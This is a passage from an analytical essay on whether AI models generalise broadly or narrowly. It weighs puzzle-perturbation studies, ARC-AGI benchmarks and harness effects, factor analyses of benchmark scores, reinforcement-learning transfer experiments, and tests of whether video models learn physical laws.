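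The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On 100 problems, a model with a true success rate of 90% will often score three points too high or too low by chance, so a small drop from the original score may be due to chance too. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The irrelevant sentences are better evidence, but nearly every detail in a school exercise is there for a reason, so a child might reasonably suspect that the small kiwis should be left out of the total. This could explain some of the errors, but it is unlikely to explain a drop of 65 points.

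*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay from 2024, describes another early result, in which models did badly on puzzles about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks and failed almost completely when researchers disguised the puzzles by replacing the usual words. In some disguised versions an object could "feast" another object, and in others random strings of characters replaced the words, which would have baffled most people too. Even so, o1-preview later did much better on both the plain and the disguised puzzles, and the essay takes this as significant evidence that language models can reason generally.

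All these results come from models that are now two years old. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the closest recent comparison, random slips would explain most of the best models' inconsistency across close variants of a question. The best current models may still sometimes rely on surface features, but they no longer fail on altered problems as dramatically as models did in 2024.

### Making the problems longer

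In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested models on four puzzles, increasing the size of each while keeping its rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move the models listed.

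Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed every time beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

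Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection was that the models had to list every move, and the longest lists exceeded their output limits. The 15-disc puzzle takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the list runs to more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve the puzzle.

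Lawsen also pointed out in his reply that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, but the scoring counted these cases as failures by the models. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the river crossing.

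Output limits can't explain the whole collapse. By the same estimate, ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size. Occasional slips may explain more. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would have a 53% chance of completing the seven-disc puzzle, which takes 127 moves, but only a 0.6% chance of completing the ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly would probably also make a mistake when writing out that many moves by hand.

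One finding does not fit this explanation. A model that could list about 100 correct moves for the Tower of Hanoi sometimes went wrong within the first few moves of a river crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, while larger river crossings are rare online. This looks like narrow generalisation, since the models did better on the kind of puzzle they had probably seen more often.

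Length is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the 30-hour formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem involved far more steps than any of these puzzles, with the advantage that a computer could check each line for mistakes.

### Rules for an invented language

A tester can also give the model rules it is very unlikely to have met. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, did this with invented languages. "Stochastic parrot" is a critical name for language models from 2021. In its strong form, it means a model only recombines words that tend to occur together and can't get beyond such patterns to their meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues described strange languages in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules for which familiar word patterns would lead to the wrong answer. They tested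 GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, running Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected 50 outputs for each rule.

One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed these pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the prompt asked for a story in a new language built from the same pairs, the share rose to 57%. The model was therefore not just repeating pairs that appeared in the prompt. In another group of tasks, models had to pair every verb with an irrelevant second verb marked with the ending "-qw". When the instructions stressed that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs.

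The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which digits and punctuation marks replaced words and even the spaces between them. Zimmerman and colleagues scored the output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct translation. With reasoning switched on, Qwen typically reached 0.65 and occasionally produced a perfect translation. GPT-4o came second with 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. With reasoning switched off, Qwen did no better than GPT-4o. Much of its success therefore depended on working through the rules before answering.

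Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong parrot view is wrong, because a system that only followed familiar word patterns would not produce a perfect translation into a language nobody had used before. They also searched eight large collections of training text and found nothing similar to the tasks. Their conclusion is about what is possible, so some successes are enough to support it.

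Zimmerman and colleagues also warn against trusting benchmarks. The models that struggled with the translation do well on standard tests, and Qwen's published score on a mathematics competition is 81.4%. They think the most likely explanation is that some of these tests do not measure what they claim to. This is less convincing than their main result. Somebody who is excellent at competition mathematics could still apply 17 unfamiliar punctuation rules badly, and this would not make the mathematics test less valid. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

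### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published the first version of his test, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Its tasks are coloured-grid puzzles like those of ARC-AGI-2. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers should not help. In the first public contest, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

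*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that making language models larger did little to raise their scores on the first test, ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, above all OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was scoring 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder, and people take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1, but models now score about 90% on it too.

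The foundation believes these scores overstate the models' ability. It describes how developers could prepare for such a test without seeing any hidden tasks. A model invents new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles of that type are really new to the model.

The foundation's evidence that something like this happened comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colour code in ARC files, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material. But the public tasks have been online since 2019, so the model could have learned the code without anyone deliberately preparing it for the test. Its knowledge of the code also doesn't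 show how much the exposure affected its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has up to seven controls: five action keys, an undo key and a click on a chosen cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then win several increasingly difficult levels. The games require only basic notions, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The rest are harder and deliberately different from these.

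The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a human reference player finishes a level in h actions and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that finishes the first three levels in as many actions as the human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%.

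The human reference comes from paid members of the public in San Francisco, ten of whom tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it, so humans can "solve 100%" of the games even though many individuals failed some. The reference for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

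The choice of reference player also affects the models' scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier rule that used the second-best of the ten players, and reports a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's April revision uses the more lenient reference and reports 0.50%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on hidden games, standard harness |
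|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A model that finished only the first, introductory level of every five-level game at human pace would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The best models in March were therefore failing even at these introductory levels, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored little more than a model would for completing them. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra completed most of the test.

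### Whether the harness counts

The table shows scores from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from a harness that uses memory features OpenAI designed for its models. The same model scored 37 points lower with the standard harness, so it is unclear whether the additional points are part of its ability.

OpenAI had raised this problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models reason privately before they act, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old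 material instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the objection is fair. A human tester who forgot every idea after each move would also do badly, and nobody would conclude that the person was unable to learn games. Chollet accepted much of the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He distinguished general settings available to every customer, which he considers fair, from software written to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

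Experiments with specialised harnesses show why he draws the line there. A team at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that with this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0% on another. The team had worked out strategies that suited some games and not others, so part of the 97.1% was their achievement.

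Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more general method in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the trial's rules were generous. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, a second model played it and the higher score counted, whereas each human tester had one attempt.

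A reasonable rule is to count a harness as part of the ability if it would help just as much on tasks its makers had never thought about. Letting a model keep its own notes and thoughts easily meets this test, but giving it a strategy for a particular type of puzzle does not. By this rule, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate score for the system that customers can use, while the 62.7% shows what the model does under poorer conditions that are the same for everyone. Neither is the true score, but they should not be mixed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness.

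The standard harness may not treat all models equally either. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with its private reasoning switched off, and in the standard harness it scored 35.2%, twice its score with a low level of reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, part of the rise from March to September could come from models getting better at leaving themselves notes, which is a useful skill but not the one the test was designed to measure.

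### Broader ability or targeted training

Models have now mastered or nearly mastered all three ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet and his colleagues designed so that models could not solve them by memorisation. This may mean that models are getting better at handling new problems. Or developers may have trained them on each type of puzzle once it became public, in which case the models have acquired three narrow skills.

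The rising scores could reflect either broad abilities or narrow skill at the tests. Scores started near zero and rose after reasoning models appeared and developers had had time to study the format. The colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning also fits both explanations, since a model with broad abilities would have been trained on the public ARC files as well. The low scores of March 2026 are ambiguous too. Skill at grid puzzles may not have carried over to games, as one would expect of a narrow skill, but a harness that discarded the models' reasoning could also have lowered the scores.

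Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning, provides better evidence because developers had less reason to prepare for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and that its score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was what one would expect if Anthropic had trained the model on puzzle games, though his test cannot show what was in the training data.

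Greg Kamradt, the ARC Prize Foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. This fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. If all the progress were general, the gains on the two sets of games should have been more alike, unless Witness is harder to improve on. Progress specific to ARC-AGI-3 should have produced little or no gain on Witness.

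GPT-6 Astra's results make it harder to defend the view that language models generalise only narrowly. ARC Prize found that, with OpenAI's memory features and the highest level of reasoning, the model used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. Before the launch, the foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games they eventually solved. The model also invented a compact notation for each game to keep track of objects, rules and plans. A system that had only stored solutions to similar games should have wasted many moves on hidden games that differed from the public ones.

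But a developer can also train a model to learn new games. If it practises on thousands of invented games, each with different rules, it may become very good at working out the rules of a new one. This would be a real ability, broader than skill at any single game, but it might not extend to work that doesn't resemble a game. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and it doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra artificial general intelligence. In Chollet's formula, the practice would count as experience and lower the model's intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't account for this practice, because it includes only the actions the model takes in the game itself.

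The *ARC-AGI-3* paper proposes, as a general rule, that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check exactly which answers are correct. It claims that human reasoning, by contrast, is not tied to knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, since an excellent chemist may reason badly about contract law. But people can often learn a new job from a few explanations and some practice, without anyone first building thousands of automatically marked exercises.

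Ning expects repeated targeted training to produce broader ability eventually. He compares puzzle games with programming, where models first mastered small fixed tests, then contests with constantly changing problems, and now work as coding agents. If other fields develop the same way, the two readings describe the same process at different stages, and models will become more general one field at a time. The pace would then depend largely on how many kinds of work developers can turn into exercises that a program can mark.

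## Whether benchmarks reveal one general ability or many separate ones

When a company releases a better model, its scores usually rise on benchmarks that seem to have little in common. Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen varied tests on which it had the best result. If developers could improve only one narrow skill at a time, we would expect some scores to rise and others not to. This broad improvement therefore looks like evidence that ability on one kind of task extends to other kinds.

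Scores on different benchmarks could rise together without reflecting one general ability, because any two things that grow over time will correlate. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but growing taller doesn't teach a child words. Newer models tend to be trained with more computation, data and reinforcement learning than older ones, and developers may have worked on each skill separately.

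### Combining benchmarks into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The formula for a model's expected score is:

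score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, GPT-4 should score 31% and GPT-5 79%.

A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models were scored on both models' benchmarks.

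The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all predictions the same. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the lack of a natural zero or unit as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, whereas a time horizon can at least be interpreted in hours.

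On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models, which is a lot for one number per model. Ho and colleagues chose the simplest formula to see whether it would work, but they say that capability is not really a single number. Some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

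### What the scores have in common

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single number can capture, without assuming in advance that one number is enough. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component would capture all the variation if the benchmarks were perfectly correlated, while no component would stand out if they were unrelated.

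Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the index's data, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The method needs a complete table, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores. This assumes that models with similar results on some tests have similar results on others. It is a reasonable way to guess a missing score, but it may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

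The first component contained about half the variation. The weights that Epoch AI lists for it are all positive, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all the benchmarks. However, benchmark scores need not be very closely correlated for the first component to contain half the variation. With standardised scores on 30 benchmarks, a correlation of 0.48 between every pair would be enough.

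To see which other components mattered, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data. Only the second was even borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

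The remaining components looked like noise, but this doesn't rule out many separate skills. If only one benchmark in the table tests a skill, principal component analysis can't distinguish that skill from random variation in that benchmark's scores.

### The deep and contingent hypotheses

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things.

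Suppose a company's models gain 10 points in both mathematics and contract review with each release:

| Model | Mathematics | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 40 | 30 |
| Release 2 | 50 | 40 |
| Release 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Release 3 with extra mathematics training, deep world | 70 | 60 |
| Release 3 with extra mathematics training, contingent world | 70 | 50 |

In the deep world, the company improved one ability and both scores rose. In the contingent world, it paid one team to work on mathematics and another to work on contracts. The first three rows are the same in both worlds. The correlation is exactly 1, the first component contains all the variation, and a hundred more releases like these would not distinguish the worlds. The company can find out only by training one skill alone and checking whether the other changes. If it trained only mathematics and contract review rose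 by 4 points, that would suggest the two skills partly depend on a shared ability.

The second component, which Epoch AI calls "Claudiness", is slight evidence for the contingent world, in which skills don't readily carry over between fields. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI thinks developers' spending on specialised training tasks for particular industries might be stronger evidence, since developers would have less need for these tasks if skills carried over well. But they might buy the tasks anyway, because specialised training could still be the fastest way to improve in a profitable industry.

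### Separating size from ability

A third possible cause of this agreement is model size. Kearns tested 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions covering tasks from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

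Kearns also used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis that allows for measurement error in each test. A standard version found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. Kearns then let the factors depend on model size and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves. This version found three factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting and improved even in fairly small models. The third was strongest on tasks with several steps, such as keeping track of objects as they change places, and appeared mostly in the largest models.

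Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was a proxy for model size, but the results only partly support this. With the S-shaped curves and no information about model size, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves seem to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns's method predicted results on left-out tasks slightly better than principal component analysis did, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

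Even if model size explained all the agreement between test scores, we still wouldn't know whether models have one general ability or many separate ones. Larger models score better on nearly everything, as we would expect if they had more of a general ability. But they may simply learn more about each subject in their training data, in which case they might do no better than smaller models on tasks the data do not cover.

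### Tasks that are hard to measure

Some sceptics of short timelines think a general factor could be real but still misleading, because developers improve what they can measure and the benefits may carry over mainly to other things that are easy to measure. Most benchmarks pose a clear question, supply the necessary information and have a definite answer. Practice on some of these tasks might improve performance on all of them, including tests the developers never considered, but do little for a model's ability to decide which problem is worth solving or notice when to ask a colleague. Principal component analysis cannot detect this failure because its only data are benchmark scores.

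In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could beat many programmers in a formal coding contest but could not do their jobs unaided for even an hour. A person with the same contest results usually could do that work. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Mollick's trials with Claude Fable 5.2 included judgements such as choosing which business to start.

The argument is hard to test, because a neglected skill becomes a benchmark as soon as somebody finds a good way to score it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes close to testing it. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside trained several models by reinforcement learning, keeping the method and number of prompts the same. Some training rewarded answers that a program could check, and some used open-ended prompts and rewarded replies that a model of human preferences rated highly. Training on checkable answers improved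 reasoning, but its gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from training on open-ended prompts. Training on open-ended prompts also brought large gains in reasoning and coding.

The first result is what the sceptics would expect, while the second suggests that developers could avoid the problem by training on less tidy tasks. However, the preference model is itself an automatic measure, and scoring a conversation with it is still much easier than judging whether someone made sound decisions over a year at work.

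### Training one skill at a time

Researchers have now run many versions of the experiment in the toy example. They train a model by reinforcement learning on one kind of task, then check for transfer, which is a rise in its scores on other kinds of task.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Its average mathematics score rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on four other reasoning tests, in science, programming, planning and medicine, rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. On tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. This last gain depended on the training method. When Huan and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate another model's worked solutions, its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to between 21% and 29%.

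Two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The models trained by imitation reached about 69% on the same test, so the original model may have had the ability but been unable to present its answers properly. Without that test, the average gain was 9.5 points, still considerable for a model trained only on mathematics.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task in the training data and fell by 3.2 points on others. But eight of the 18 got worse even on the kinds of task they had trained on, so they had no gains to transfer to other tasks.

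Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Training on mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points but lowered the average score in other fields by 1.8. Among those fields, programming improved while law, finance and medicine got worse. The same training raised a small Llama model's scores outside mathematics by 1.4 points, a modest but statistically significant gain.

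Huan and colleagues may have found much more transfer than Hu and colleagues because the two teams started with different models. Huan's team began with a model that had mostly just learned to predict text, so reinforcement learning may have taught it general habits, such as working through a problem before answering. Hu's small model had already learned from DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length. If so, part of the transfer is a one-time benefit.

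Other experiments support this suspicion. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on algorithmic puzzles, and its algebra score rose from 24% to 53%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points, even though the model remained poor at the games. The model may just have learned to give its answers in the required form, and probably hadn't discovered a deep link between games and algebra. After training on algebra or games, scores on ARC puzzles fell by about 2 points.

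*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer in a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's actions. Training the model only on command-line sessions improved its predictions by 14 points for command-line sessions and by about 12 points for both software work and web search. The researchers think it learned general facts about how actions have effects and how errors spread. This is plausible, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which would be very quick for learning new knowledge.

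How well skills transfer between tasks seems to depend heavily on how similar the tasks are. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tested small models in six social settings. The largest transfer was between two kinds of price haggling, where training on one raised the score on the other from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on calendar scheduling made models much worse at haggling and at job interviews. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual tasks, suggests that such losses can occur when a model learns a default strategy that works for the tasks it practises and then applies it to tasks where it is wrong.

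A model's earlier training matters too. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on each of six subjects separately. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training was on a different subject. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and questions about tables improved meaningfully only with training on the same kind of task. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first three subjects are common in pre-training data and the other three are rarer, so training on other subjects may mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

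The experiments gave conflicting results for mathematics, which matters because companies train models on it so heavily. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped with other subjects more than training on anything else did. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the directions in which training on different subjects would change a model's parameters. The changes for mathematics and programming conflicted with those for almost every other subject, and most strongly with each other. The researchers suspect that their Qwen3 models had already learned so much of both that further training improved only specialised skills. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also used a Qwen3 model and found that training on other subjects disrupted mathematics and science more than logic and puzzles. Cheng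 and colleagues had found nearly the reverse with an older Qwen model.

These results fit a mix of general and separate abilities. Practice on mathematics improves science and programming, so abilities are not all independent, but a single ability can't drive all scores either, because calendar practice makes a model worse at job interviews. Training on one task helps with similar tasks and with tasks the model can already partly do. The benefit shrinks as tasks become less similar, and training sometimes makes the model worse at them.

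The largest of these models has 35 billion parameters, and most were trained only briefly, on one subject. Leading companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, which may produce habits that transfer to more tasks, and outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on those models. Pre-training is also better evidence for one general ability than any of these experiments. Epoch AI notes that early language models trained only to predict text beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

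A model could look general to its users even if training on one kind of task improves only similar kinds, provided developers cover enough kinds. For example, if training on one kind also improves four similar kinds, developers need exercises for only a fifth of all kinds. Without any such transfer, they need exercises for every kind, including those that nobody yet knows how to score.

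## Whether video models learn physical laws

With language models, researchers can rarely say how far a test lies from the training data. Video models allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers can train a model on videos of balls moving at some speeds, test it on others, and compare the results with the laws of motion. They can also measure how far the test speeds are from the training speeds.

A generated video can easily look like a real recording while showing events that break the laws of nature. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, gave the model Runway Gen 3 a scene in which someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of the model's continuation looked good, but a candle appeared as soon as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it.

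The way developers train video models helps explain such results. The model learns to remove noise from real clips, and training penalises its average error over the whole picture. If a ball covers 1% of the picture, drawing it in the wrong place spoils only about 2%, where the ball should be and where it was drawn. The walls, table and lighting count for far more. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) add in *Physion-Eval* that internet video is full of common motions and film editing but has few clean views of physical interactions.

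The scale of footage is also ambiguous. A ball that seems to fall too slowly could be large and far away, or the clip could be in slow motion. A model can therefore produce convincing video even if it only roughly approximates how fast things fall.

Some researchers still expect video models to learn physics through prediction. They argue that reliably predicting a thrown ball's path requires some grasp of how such balls move, and that language models learned grammar just by predicting text. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't test causes by intervening, as a child does by pushing a toy, so it has to separate causes from coincidences in other people's recordings. Motamed and colleagues set out both arguments and lean towards optimism about prediction.

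### Simulated balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video models learn physical laws by using a simulated two-dimensional world whose laws they knew exactly. (A world model is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change.) The simulations showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell under gravity. They trained each diffusion model from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips of one of these kinds of motion. Most models had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters.

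Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program located the balls in the generated frames and calculated their speeds. The error was the average difference between these speeds and the true ones.

The in-distribution test used new clips with speeds and sizes from the range used in training. Larger models and more data reduced the error. For a ball at constant speed, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model with the most data. The program's measuring error was 0.010, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

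The out-of-distribution test used speeds or sizes outside the trained range. The same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high, and neither more training data nor a larger model consistently reduced the error. A model with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training data grew from 30,000 to 3 million clips. A still larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better.

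The third test used new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues took eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and dropped four of them into each scene along with a red ball. This gives 70 possible combinations, and they kept ten for testing. Human raters judged 67% of the model's test clips physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on all 60, the figure was 24%.

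The larger sets of combinations also contained more videos, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of variety and quantity. But the model trained on only six combinations produced 3% abnormal clips for those six. It had enough examples to learn them well, so lack of variety was probably the main reason it failed on other combinations.

### Imitating the nearest case

Kang and colleagues then trained a model on balls moving from left to right at speeds from 2.5 to 4 and tested it on slower ones. The generated balls sped up towards the trained range. When the training data also included mirror-image clips, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction, apparently because the closest match was a clip of a ball moving from right to left.

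Appearance could also override physics. In one experiment, all the balls in the training clips were one colour and all the squares were another, and no object ever changed shape. When the model was shown a ball in the squares' colour, it turned the ball into a square right after the opening frames. It made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases. When colour and speed had always gone together in training, the model kept the colour of an object with an unfamiliar pairing and changed its speed. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar training case instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in the choice of case, followed by size, speed and shape.

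Other results are harder to explain as pure copying. A model trained on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 drifted towards fast or slow when given a medium speed. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two ranges, the model got most of the missing speeds right. For collisions, it did well on untrained pairs of speeds that lay among the trained pairs and badly on pairs outside them. Another model was trained on clips of a square moving while a ball stayed still, and of a ball bouncing off a wall while a square stayed still. It could correctly generate both moving at once, which no training clip showed.

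Researchers have interpreted these findings in opposite ways. Kang and colleagues stress that the models failed outside the range they were trained on, and conclude that scale alone will not enable models to discover physical laws. Motamed and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that video models can learn specific laws if they have enough data.

### Whether small models are informative

One objection is that these models were tiny and trained only on coloured shapes. Wan 2.2, a released model used in several of the tests below, has a version with 27 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as Kang and colleagues' largest model. It was also trained on real-world footage, in which things move at many different speeds. Training only on speeds between 2.5 and 4 does little to favour a universal law of constant speed over a rule that holds only in that range, since both fit the data equally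 well.

The objection is a strong argument against applying the numbers to commercial models, but a weaker one against the method. Kang and colleagues deliberately trained from scratch, because outsiders can't list the speeds in a commercial model's training footage and so can't be sure that a test speed is new to it. Within the experiment, out-of-distribution errors did not improve as parameters grew fourteenfold and data a hundredfold. This doesn't rule out an improvement at much larger scale or with richer data.

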